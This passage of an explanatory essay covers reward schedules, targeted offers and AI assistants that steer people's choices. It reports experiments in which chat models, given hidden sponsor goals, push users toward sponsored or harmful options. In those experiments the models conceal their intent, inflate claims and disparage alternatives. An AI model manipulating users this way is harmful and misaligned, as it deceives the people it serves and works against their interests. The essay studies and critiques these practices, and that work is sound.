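A separately trained adversary used a different strategy against Q-learners. In the first half, it gave the target only a few rewards and the other side none, which was enough to keep the chance of choosing the target at around 70 to 80 percent. Near the end, it used up the other side's rewards while rewarding the target more heavily to cancel their effect. With this strategy, real Q-learning programs chose the target 73.4 percent of the time.

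Neither adversary worked well on the other's opponent. The one trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 percent of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the network that imitates people to choose it 58.1 percent of the time. Both figures come from simulations, but they agree with Dan and Loewenstein's result for mismatched models. Anyone who wants to steer people this way needs a good record of how those people choose. Companies that log their users' clicks may already have one, and Dezfouli and colleagues list the ability to use existing data as an advantage of their method.

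The method was also tested on a task without rewards. In a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. An adversary that controlled only the order of the shapes, and had no information about the individual, raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. It spread the rare shapes across the session but put more of them towards the end, when people were making more mistakes. The effect is small, perhaps because the adversary had so little control and information.

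### Buying trust and spending it

The third task of Dezfouli and colleagues, a ten-round trust game, is closer to an ordinary relationship between a customer and a company. In each round, a person acting as the investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee, in this case an adversary. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the adversary can return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled sum.

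Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against random repayments, and these people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers trained a network on these choices to simulate an investor, then trained two adversaries. They trained one to maximize its own earnings over the ten rounds and the other to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

The earnings-maximising adversary began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned as much as 75 percent to encourage larger investments. With 209 human investors, it earned significantly more than the fairness adversary or a strategy of random repayments.

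The fairness adversary, which played the trustee, was meant to equalize the two players' earnings. This is possible in a round only if the investor sends at least 5 of her 20 units. If she sends 10, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves both with 20. But an investor who sends 4 keeps 16 while the trustee receives 12, and no repayment can close that gap. This adversary therefore also made high repayments early on to encourage investment, and later repaid in proportion to what it received. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than the other adversary or random repayments.

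The two adversaries open in much the same way, so an investor in the second round would have trouble telling which one she faced. Early generosity is therefore weak evidence of what a system is scored on. The first few repayments are hard to call deceptive in themselves, since the money is real and the investor can see it, but she may be wrong to expect the pattern to continue.

### The competition and its two winners

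The competition's organisers tested the submitted schedules on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, paying each 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward they found. They gave each person one schedule and assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well. Two 2025 papers in *Nature Communications* reported the results, and they seem at first to name different winners.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm called RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", which contains no fitted model of learning. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, the idea arose when colleagues trying early schedules in the lab kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people like a pattern they can predict and will stay with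 an option to follow it.

RaCaS at first rewards every second click on the target, then every third from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26 and every fifth from trial 41. From trial 61, the rewards become more frequent again. If the participant tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only after she has settled on the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, RaCaS returns to an easier version of the pattern. It gives the other side's rewards only when she seems committed to the target, at the same moment as a target reward, or in the final trials, when it has to use up whatever remains.

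The 262 people given the RaCaS schedule chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, more than under any other entry. Two nearly identical versions scored 70.4 and 69.2 percent, so the result is less likely to be luck. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast the effect size, 1.16 standard deviations, with a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.04 for nudges after correcting for unpublished failures. This comparison favors RaCaS because most nudges try to change decisions that people have other reasons to care about, while participants in this experiment had no prior preference for one side of the screen.

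Participants whose choices were more one-sided tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.35). Those who chose the target between 40 and 60 percent of the time found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. People who kept exploring could pick up the rewards that RaCaS had to leave on the other side near the end. They may also have been more attentive, so the steering may not explain the whole difference. On average, RaCaS participants earned about as much as they would have by clicking at random. The steering cost them at most the few extra cents they could have found by exploring more.

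The other paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach in their task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on the CATIE model and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE, which Ori Plonsky designed with Ido Erev, is named for the tendencies it combines: Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. An earlier paper on the same kind of learning, *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, describes a pattern in which a good outcome briefly makes people less likely to choose the best option. Q-learning cannot produce this pattern because, in that model, a reward never lowers the value of the option that gave it.

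The competition most likely had two winners because it had two tracks. RaCaS ran in the dynamic track. CATIE probably won the static track, in which schedules were fixed in advance, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of that track. The university's announcement does not mention the tracks, so it reads as if CATIE had beaten every entry. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also compared two versions of RaCaS with the best static schedule. One came out 3 to 8 percentage points ahead and the other 2 to 7, which puts the static winner at about 65 percent.

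This leaves it less clear than either paper suggests whether models or intuition produce better schedules. *Behind RaCaS* reports that its designers' best intuitive schedule in the static track reached roughly 64 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the winner's result. In the dynamic track, a hand-written rule won, but the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which relied entirely on a fitted model, had already reached 70 percent with different people on the same task. The evidence is more consistent that reacting to each person's choices helps. Both methods that did so got people to choose the target about twice as often as the other side, using no personal data beyond their clicks.

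### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

Participants in these experiments cannot detect the schedule because each sees only her own results. An outsider with access to many people's records might detect it. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes an audit based on the choices people make.

The researchers fit a recurrent network to people's choices, using only four units so that its behavior could be inspected. When someone repeatedly picks the same option without reward, the network's estimate of her inclination shifts a little each time until it settles at a value called a fixed point. Each combination of choice and result has its own fixed point. In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option was −0.24 under ordinary schedules and +1.11 under adversarial ones. If these values are log-odds of choosing the target,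 the probability of choosing it rises from 44 to 75 percent. On this reading, repeated failures would normally leave people close to indifferent, but under the adversary they still leaned towards the target. This would fit with the adversary rewarding the target only occasionally.

An auditor would fit the small network to each user's log, compute this fixed point and flag users whose value lies outside the range found among people who are not being steered. George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points before steering predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and that the 36 percent who resisted were nearly indifferent at the start.

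These results warrant caution because the evidence comes from two laboratory tasks, a two-option choice and a go/no-go task, and the paper's two workshop versions describe the result differently. According to one, the adversary reshapes the whole landscape of fixed points. In the other, George and colleagues report that in the two-option task the fixed points moved significantly after no reward but not after a reward (p = 0.396). The adversary may have left the post-reward points alone, or the data may have been too noisy to show a smaller change.

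Starting values may predict who is susceptible partly because of a statistical artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting value, as the units suggest, then people who start high have more room to fall and those who start low have more room to rise. Two unrelated measurements with the same spread would give a correlation of −0.71 between the starting value and the change, with a slope of −1. George and colleagues found −0.60 and −0.86.

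The audit also needs a sample of unsteered behaviour for comparison, which is hard to find if a platform has been adjusting rewards for all its users for years. A reader may also become more patient with her favourite newspaper because it has improved, so a shift in her fixed point would be a reason to examine the platform's reward schedule but would not show that anyone designed the schedule to steer her.

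### A mistaken estimate or a new taste

Of the four things that a reward can change, these experiments mainly concern beliefs. The two sides held equal numbers of rewards, and nobody asked the participants which side they liked. According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, participants formed a false estimate of reality from incomplete evidence. The less often they tried the non-target side, the easier it was for RaCaS to place that side's rewards where they would go unseen. When participants did try it, they often found nothing, so the target side did give them more rewards per click.

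People misjudged how many rewards the other side held, but they were less wrong about what would happen if they switched. A dynamic schedule assigns the other side's rewards to moments when people are unlikely to choose it, so for most of the session they are right to expect little from it. Their mistake is to treat this as a fixed property of that side, when it depends on their own choices. They are also wrong to expect little near the end, when the leftover rewards build up on the side they have given up on.

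Besides a mistaken estimate, another possible explanation is that people tend to repeat what they have just done, regardless of the reward. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) shows how to model this with a "choice kernel", a running record of how often someone has recently picked each option. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* reports experiments in which people preferred one of two options of equal value. In one experiment, a model based on repetition fitted the choices better overall than models based on value alone. If repetition explains part of the 70 percent, some of the preference might survive even after participants learn that the two sides were equal.

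Shani-Narkiss and colleagues favour another account, in which people value regularity for its own sake. If they are right, RaCaS worked by making the target the only option that satisfied a taste people already had, not by giving them a new one. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for patterns from a wish for control, a dislike of risk or the direct effect of correct predictions.

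The studies described here ended when the rewards did, but an experiment could distinguish some of these explanations by adding a second stage. The researchers would tell participants that each side had held 25 rewards, switch to a schedule that doesn't depend on participants' choices, and record what they choose. If participants favored the target only because they were mistaken about the rewards, that bias should fade quickly. A bias caused by habit would fade more slowly, and one that lasted for weeks would start to suggest that their preferences had shifted.

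The tasks were also short and had almost no consequences. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a comparable online task in which people took an average of 4.6 minutes to make 100 choices. With one cent at stake per click, a participant may reasonably decide that working out the schedule isn't worth the effort, though she might be more careful with a subscription. But an app can adjust its rewards for months, and it doesn't have to give the competing option an equal share of them.

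An assistant trying this on the news reader would need to control what she finds in both papers. It could show her the Courier's best stories whenever she opens that paper, and save the Ledger's best stories for mornings when she is unlikely to look. She would conclude that the Ledger had got worse. Participants in the experiments could check the other option only by giving up a turn. The news reader can buy a copy of the Ledger or ask a friend who reads it, unless she gets all her news through the assistant.

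## Choosing which offer to make to which person

The assistant that gave the news reader 5 dollars could have made the same offer to thousands of other people. Many would have ignored it, and some would have taken the Courier anyway. Companies that hand out coupons, bonuses and free bets also have to decide who gets them, and many leave the choice to software that predicts how each customer will respond.

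### What an offer adds

These systems try to predict uplift, which is how much an offer raises the probability that someone does what the company wants. For a person with features x, such as past purchases and time since the last visit:

uplift(x) = P(buys, given the offer and x) − P(buys, given no offer and x)

A subscriber who renews every year has a high chance of buying but almost no uplift, so a discount for her is wasted money.

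Nobody can observe one person's uplift, because each person either gets the offer or doesn't. Past promotions are a poor guide if the company chose who received them. When a shop emails coupons to its regulars, coupon holders will buy more than other customers, but they would have anyway. Handing out some offers at random solves this problem. *Robust portfolio optimization model for electronic coupon allocation* (2024) uses data from such a giveaway, in which a customer had a 1 in 7 chance of getting a given coupon (88,000 of 616,000). The method multiplies the spending of each customer who got the coupon by 7, and the spending of each who didn't by −7/6. These weights make up for the unequal group sizes, so the average over all customers estimates the extra spending that the coupon caused. Averaging over many similar customers estimates the uplift for people like them, though the result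 for any single customer is meaningless.

### Spending the budget

Suppose customer A buys with probability 0.60 without a coupon and 0.65 with one, while customer B buys with probability 0.10 without one and 0.30 with one. The coupon takes 5 dollars off, and every buyer who has one uses it.

| | 100 customers like A | 100 customers like B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without the coupon | 60 | 10 |
| Buyers with the coupon | 65 | 30 |
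| Extra sales | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of the coupons | 325 dollars | 150 dollars |
| Cost per extra sale | 65 dollars | 7.50 dollars |

B gets the coupon even though A is the better customer, because most of the money spent on people like A goes to those who would have paid full price. A company with a fixed budget ranks customers by uplift per dollar and works down the list until the budget is spent. If each sale earns 20 dollars before the discount, people like A should get no coupon even when the budget is unlimited, because the five extra sales bring in 100 dollars and cost 325.

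Real systems also choose the size of the coupon. In *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026), each user has a starting probability of responding, p₀, and a sensitivity, η, which is how much each dollar of coupon adds to the log-odds of responding. The system divides the uplift from a coupon worth q dollars by its expected cost, and issues the coupon only if the result passes a threshold. With γ for the chance that a responder redeems the coupon, that ratio simplifies to:

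uplift per dollar = (1 − p₀) × (1 − e^(−ηq)) / (γq)

The first factor is large for people who are unlikely to act without a coupon, and the second is large for people who respond strongly to a little money. If γ is the same for every coupon, the ratio also falls as q rises, so the smallest coupon on the list always gives the best return.

*Spending Money Wisely* (2020) reports an online trial of such targeting on a shopping platform, comparing three policies, each applied to more than 1.2 million users. With no coupons, 10.7 percent of users bought something. When everyone could get a coupon, 13.7 percent bought something, at a cost of 19.4 yuan per extra purchase. When a model picked the recipients by uplift, 13.0 percent did, at 14.2 yuan per extra purchase. Targeting kept about three-quarters of the increase in buyers and made each extra purchase about a quarter cheaper. The trial measured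 only purchases and cost, so it can't show whether buyers were glad of what they bought.

The results also depend on what the company measures. According to *FunnelCausalNet* (2026), a paper on coupons with several discount levels, ranking customers by extra purchases can give a very different order from ranking them by extra revenue. Someone who responds to every coupon with a tiny order would rank high on purchases but low on revenue.

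### Updating the choice with every customer

A company can run one randomised trial, fit a model and use it for months, or it can keep learning with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries offers and favours those that earn the most from each kind of customer. For each customer, the bandit picks an offer based on her features, records what the company earned and updates its estimate of what that offer earns from similar customers. The update can follow the Q-learning formula, with the company's program as the learner and the company's earnings as the reward.

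Most of the time the bandit picks the offer with the highest estimate. Occasionally it tries another, because a few unlucky results could otherwise make it drop a good offer permanently. With the figures above, it would come to estimate that a customer like A earns the company 12 dollars on average without a coupon and 9.75 with one, while a customer like B earns it 2 dollars without and 4.50 with. It would settle on giving coupons only to B. If B later began to buy at full price, the occasional visits without a coupon would reveal this, and the bandit would stop giving him coupons.

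A simple bandit treats each visit as a separate problem. Unlike a system scored on a year of revenue, it isn't rewarded for making B easier to tempt next month, so it has no incentive to influence his future tastes. It may still change them by getting him used to discounts, and it will then adapt its offers to his new tastes.

### Who responds most

B's uplift of 0.20 could have several causes. He may be short of money, so that 5 dollars decides whether he can afford the product. He may never have heard of it. Or he may find offers hard to resist and regret what he buys. A system that ranks people by uplift will send him the same coupon in each case. If shopping at two in the morning predicts a strong response, the system will favour people who shop then, even though nobody designed it to target tiredness or poor self-control.

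People who are trying to quit are a particular worry. Someone who has decided to give up betting is unlikely to bet without an offer, so 1 − p₀ is large for her. If a free bet tends to break her resolve, η is also large, and she ranks near the top of the list. The company is then paying for an act she has a meta-preference against, but the uplift calculation doesn't include that preference.

Some evidence suggests that at-risk gamblers respond more to marketing. The systematic review *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* describes a 2022 survey by Wardle and colleagues in which British sports bettors at higher risk of harm were more likely to report that marketing prompted unplanned spending. The differences were large, but the survey relied on people's own accounts and couldn't measure how much they spent.

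In September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of DraftKings, an American betting company, and Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes its central passages. Jayden Butts, a former DraftKings data analyst, tested a machine-learning model on real casino customers. Each week the model used their recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", and the company marked people with below-average scores for fewer incentives. Butts described the core question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" Tupikova's *NYT* (2026), a summary for the trade site iGaming Times, dates the model to 2023 and describes it as ranking players by how much they would lose per promotion. This is ordinary targeting by revenue, since a betting company's revenue comes from its customers' losses.

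Former employees also told the Times that DraftKings had dropped a project to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. One of them, Jake Shannin, said that even simple rules did better than guessing. Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, replied that leaders had judged that the method was not evidence-based, and that the company's marketing tools were no different from other companies'. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November the company told three lawmakers that it does not target likely losers, but withheld its figures on losses and revenue.

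The employees' accounts are good evidence of what the company tried to predict, but they don't show how much more the chosen customers bet, or whether they wanted to. Other reports are weaker evidence. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*, a former employee of FanDuel, a rival, told CBS News that FanDuel used customer data to win back people who were taking a break from gambling, and Baltimore has sued both companies over alleged targeting of vulnerable bettors. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how Pearson lost 10,000 dollars while imitating a compulsive gambler. The day after he lost 1,800 dollars in one night, he received an email welcoming him to a VIP programme. A simple threshold on the amount he had staked could have triggered that email just as well as a learned model.

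### A trial of switching the offers off

The best evidence on the effects of betting offers comes from an Australian experiment that removed them. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) recruited regular bettors who were willing to stop receiving emails, texts, calls and app notifications from betting companies. About half were at moderate or high risk of problem gambling. The researchers randomly assigned some to opt out and send proof, while the rest kept receiving marketing. For two weeks in August 2023, participants reported every 48 hours on their bets, their spending and ten possible harms, such as feeling distressed about betting.

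| Average per person | Kept receiving offers (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Spending over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | −39% |
| Harms per 48-hour survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

The effects are large, but the two groups may not have been alike. Rockloff and colleagues told one group to opt out, then dropped the 151 people who sent no proof, well over half the group. The other group didn't have to prove anything. Those who collected screenshots from every betting company may have been more organised, or keener to cut down, than the average participant. They also completed more of the surveys. Rockloff and colleagues acknowledge possible "minor imbalances", which seems to understate the problem. Comparing everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they sent proof, would have been a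 safer test.

The study has other limitations. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, all the results are self-reported, and people told to opt out may have taken that as a cue to take a break from betting. The study also covered only sports and race betting, so some of the money may have gone to other kinds of gambling.

The researchers tried to find out what participants wanted by comparing their planned and actual spending and asking how much of their betting was on impulse. Both measures proved unreliable, so they left both out of the main analysis, and the experiment didn't establish what people wanted. Those who opted out were already betting less in the first survey. This hints that the offers worked as discounts or reminders, whose absence would matter at once, rather than by building up a taste for betting, which might be expected to fade gradually. But two weeks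 is too short to rule out a slower change. The study also didn't examine how the companies chose their messages, so it can't show whether AI targeting makes them more effective.

### Bonuses for workers

Ride-hailing and delivery companies make similar offers to their workers. A "quest" pays a driver a lump sum for finishing a set number of trips within a few days. If a quest pays 60 dollars for 30 trips, a driver who has done 28 and wants to go home can earn an extra 60 dollars by doing two more, while a driver who has done 10 has little reason to change her plans. A company that used uplift to set each driver's target would put it just above the number of trips she would have made anyway.

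Trip counts would show whether the bonus worked for the company, but not whether the driver wanted the longer day. She may be glad of the $60, or she may have meant to stop at six and resent the target that kept her working. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask drivers at the start of the week how long they would like to work, then ask after the bonus had ended whether they were content with the hours they worked.

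### When a tailored offer helps

Tailored discounts can bring in people who could not otherwise buy. Suppose a subscription costs 4 dollars a month to provide, and one reader would pay up to 15 for it and another up to 9. If the company can set only one price, it earns the most by charging 15 and serving only the first reader, for a profit of 11 dollars (charging both 9 would earn 10). A 7-dollar coupon for the second reader lets him subscribe for 8. He is better off, the company earns another 4 dollars, and the first reader still pays 15.

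The same method can also raise prices. If the first reader would pay only 13 dollars, the company earns most from a single price of 9 dollars, at which both readers subscribe. Once it can send a coupon to the second reader alone, it can charge the first 13 dollars. Whether personalised discounts help customers overall therefore depends on what the company would have charged without them, which a trial that counts only extra sales doesn't measure.

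The case for tailoring offers is stronger when people choose the goal themselves. Someone who wants to walk more might ask an app to pay her for reaching 8,000 steps, and the app could save its budget for the days when a reward would make the most difference. The calculation is the same as for the free bet, but she chose what the app counts and asked for the reward, so her meta-preferences favour it. The app's developers would still need to check for crowding out after the payments stop, because it wouldn't show in her step count until then. A betting company could likewise use its predictions to withhold free bets when a customer is close to a limit she set.

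### Agents that hire people

A coupon system picks from offers that a company has approved, but an AI agent with access to money can write its own offer and decide whom to pay. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, serves such agents. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), an agent connects through a programming interface, searches for workers by skill, location and rate, and books one. The platform holds the payment in escrow and releases it when the task is complete.

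RentAHuman's advertised figures can overstate its scale. On 20 February the site advertised 12,049 "bounties", but the same study found only 303 listings, which together offered 12,049 places for workers. By December the site was advertising more than 787,000 worker profiles, but that figure doesn't show how many people get paid. A reporter earned nothing in two days of trying, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

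The most careful count is in YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). The study collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised a task. On the site, 676 of these were labelled as coming from humans, 72 from agents or bots, and 31 from "other". The 72 came from 20 requester names, and nobody has verified the labels. More than half of the 779 listings were already cancelled, and the study did not observe whether anyone did the work or was paid.

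In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that humans post most of the listings. One worker earned 70 dollars for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist had offered the money. Some anecdotes describe agents hiring by themselves. Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more. It is fair to conclude that agents can now pay people directly and that a few have done so, but the evidence beyond anecdote covers offers, not payments, and none of it covers how the offers affected anyone's preferences.

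Most of these offers pay for labour, which changes a worker's options but not necessarily her opinions. Some also pay for statements. YeckehZaare found that 123 of the 779 listings required the worker to publish something others could see, and 190 required her to use an outside account. Such posts can mislead others, as the news reader's five stars can, and readers may also be unable to tell whether a person or a program decided what a post should say.

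## Chat assistants that steer users towards a sponsor's choice

In the first example, the 5 dollars went to the news reader. The Courier could instead pay the company that runs her assistant for each new subscriber. She would get no credit, and the Ledger would still be worth 3 dollars a month more to her than the Courier. For the company to earn the fee, the assistant would have to change what she believes about the two newspapers or what she wants from a newspaper. *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, a paper on how language models handle such conflicts of interest, gives a clearer case, in which the sponsored product costs more than a rival but is otherwise equal.

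### Why a chat blurs advice and advertising

On a search page, adverts are separate items that users can scroll past, block or learn to spot by where they usually sit, though many users still fail to recognise them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that this separation disappears in a chat, because the model that answers the question also picks which products to mention and how to describe them.

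A label can mark a product as sponsored, but an assistant can also promote that product through what it says about competitors. If the Courier sponsors an assistant that helps a reader choose a newspaper, the assistant can favor the Courier without naming it by saying that the Ledger is thorough but that some subscribers find it dry. A label also doesn't show when the assistant has left out a competing paper. And since the reader has probably told the assistant what she is looking for, it can present the Courier as the answer to her own request.

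### Two thousand readers choose a book

Salvi and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of steering by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one title, which they were promised they would receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", but told participants this in only one condition. Because of the random selection, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20 percent of the time.

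One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five randomly assigned models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored.

| Condition | How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
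|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | At the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First among the assistant's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | As in chat placement, but the model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | As in persuasion, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
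| Concealed persuasion | As in persuasion, but the model had instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat did not by itself change the share of readers who took a sponsored book by a statistically significant amount (first two rows). Instructing the models to persuade led about 34 more out of every 100 readers to take one than under chat placement. The five models did not differ significantly in any condition.

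Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the rate under search placement. That comparison is generous because the search placement rate, 22.4 percent, was not significantly above chance. Chat placement is the better baseline, and persuasion still more than doubled its rate.

The effect of the labels is uncertain. With labels, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower. This difference was not significant, and the standard errors allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers also recruited the labelled and concealed groups in February 2026, a couple of weeks after the other three, so participants were not randomly assigned across all five conditions. Even a 12-point drop would leave almost half of the readers choosing a sponsored book.

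### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

The scores are low mainly because most people noticed no bias. Under open persuasion, only 22.3 percent reported any, though 80.1 percent of the books they named were sponsored. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6 percent reported bias, and 68.0 percent of the books they named were sponsored. An operator who tells the model to be discreet therefore loses some sales but has fewer suspicious customers.

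The 35.1 percent for the labelled group may leave out some readers who noticed the labels. A reader who saw "Sponsored" beside a book and took it for ordinary advertising could honestly answer that she had perceived no bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to how the assistant argued.

### Underselling everything else

The researchers sorted the models' tactics into eleven types and had three other language models look for them in every conversation, counting a tactic only when all three agreed. Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes more often (by 65 points), and more often made claims about a book's reception that could not be confirmed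 from the catalogue (by 43 points). Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points.

The other books got caveats and warnings more often than the sponsored one, by 55 points, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read them more often, by 42 points. These two tactics predicted the reader's choice better than any form of praise. They may not have caused it, because the models' tactics depended on how each conversation went, and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have drawn cooler remarks about the rest. If they did cause it, that would help explain why labels had so little effect, since a label on one book doesn't show that a warning about another is part of the promotion. The models used almost the same tactics with labels as without, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

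### The book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people wanted the books they had been steered to. Each participant could keep the chosen book or take 1 dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Participants believed throughout that they would get the book, but a logistical problem later led the researchers to pay them its price instead.

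Before the explanation, between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept their book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Afterwards, the share fell by 3.2 points under chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions. It fell by 1.2 points under search placement, which was not significant. Five points is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

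Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, reasoning that people who had merely gone along with the assistant would have readily taken a dollar instead of their chosen book. But most people in every condition took the dollar, about two-thirds overall, even though the average book in the catalogue cost 7.40 dollars. The persuaded readers' conviction was no weaker than that of other participants, who had little.

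The test also compares the book with money, not with the books the reader passed over. The news reader might refuse a dollar to give up the Courier and still prefer the Ledger. In the study, the sponsored book was one of five close matches to the reader's request, so several of them may have suited her about equally well. An assistant can push someone from one such book to another without changing her tastes, and she will be as willing to keep the second as the first. Offering to swap the sponsored book for any other she had seen would have tested her preference more directly.

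The average keeping rates may also hide some regret, because they cover everyone in a condition, including those who chose an unsponsored book and those who would have picked the sponsored one anyway. If the 34 in 100 readers whose choice was changed by persuasion kept their books only 25 percent of the time, and everyone else 35 percent, the overall rate would fall by about 3 points, too little to detect reliably in groups of 400.

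A reward can change people's options, statements, beliefs or preferences. Here it didn't change the options, because every reader chose from the same catalogue at no cost, and nobody paid the readers for a statement. That leaves beliefs and preferences. The tactics suggest mostly a change in beliefs, since readers heard inflated claims about one book and discouraging ones about the rest. Learning that a book was sponsored doesn't show a reader which of those claims were false, so readers who keep their choice after disclosure may still be relying on a false claim. It is just as hard to interpret the choices readers dropped after the explanation. The share who kept their choice fell by 3.2 points even under chat placement, where the descriptions were neutral, which suggests that some people were reacting to the hidden promotion itself. Whether a desire is someone's own if it persists after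 disclosure is a separate philosophical question.

The effect could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. People would probably take more care when spending their own money on something that matters more. But a real sponsor wouldn't choose which books to promote at random, and an assistant that promoted each book to the readers most likely to want it might sell more. The experiment covered a single choice, so it can't show whether people would become easier to steer after months of good advice or suspicious after a few bad purchases.

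### When the sponsored option is worse

Another experiment gave its 233 participants problems that had a best answer, so wrong choices were easier to identify than with books, which are largely a matter of taste. Half of the problems dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker within a budget, and half with emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each came with four options, one designed to be the best and three that were harmful in different ways. The harmful trackers, for instance, were a suspicious pre-order, an overpriced model and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

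Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had a summary of the participant's personality. One was neutral and was told to help. A second had a hidden objective. Its instructions offered 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the best. The points were not used to train the model. A third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

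| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: changed for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: changed for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: changed for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: changed for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
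| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not measurably increase the steering, so an operator would need only a sentence stating the goal, not expertise in psychology. In the purchase problems, the assistant given only the hidden objective raised the average rating of its target from 5.5 to 7.0 and lowered that of the best option from 6.4 to 5.8. The neutral assistant raised the best option's average rating from 6.2 to 7.2, so people who got the steering version also missed out on the help the neutral one gave.

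The "changed for the worse" figures include switches from one harmful option to another, which partly explains why the neutral assistant's figure for purchases is as high as 28.3 percent. The signs of influence come from people's comments about their general impressions, and a direct question might have brought out more suspicion.

The larger limitation is that participants judged what would suit an imaginary person with a set budget and needs, and nothing happened to them if they got it wrong. A higher rating for the overpriced tracker shows that a participant changed their belief about which tracker fit the description, but it doesn't show that they came to want one.

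Greubel, Guhling and Herweg studied dominated investments, meaning those for which another available option is plainly better. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), they found that biased AI recommendations can mislead even people who would have chosen very well on their own. Such choices depend little on taste, so this is further evidence that an assistant can mislead people, but it is little evidence about whether one can change what they want.

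### Adverts inside everyday help

Most conversations with assistants aren't about shopping, but companies can put adverts in them too. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that identified the topic of each request, picked a matching product, built a profile of the user from the chat and worked the product into its reply. The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no adverts, hidden adverts or adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply, running on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Participants used the chatbot to plan meals, write stories or draft cover letters, and believed they were assessing its personality.

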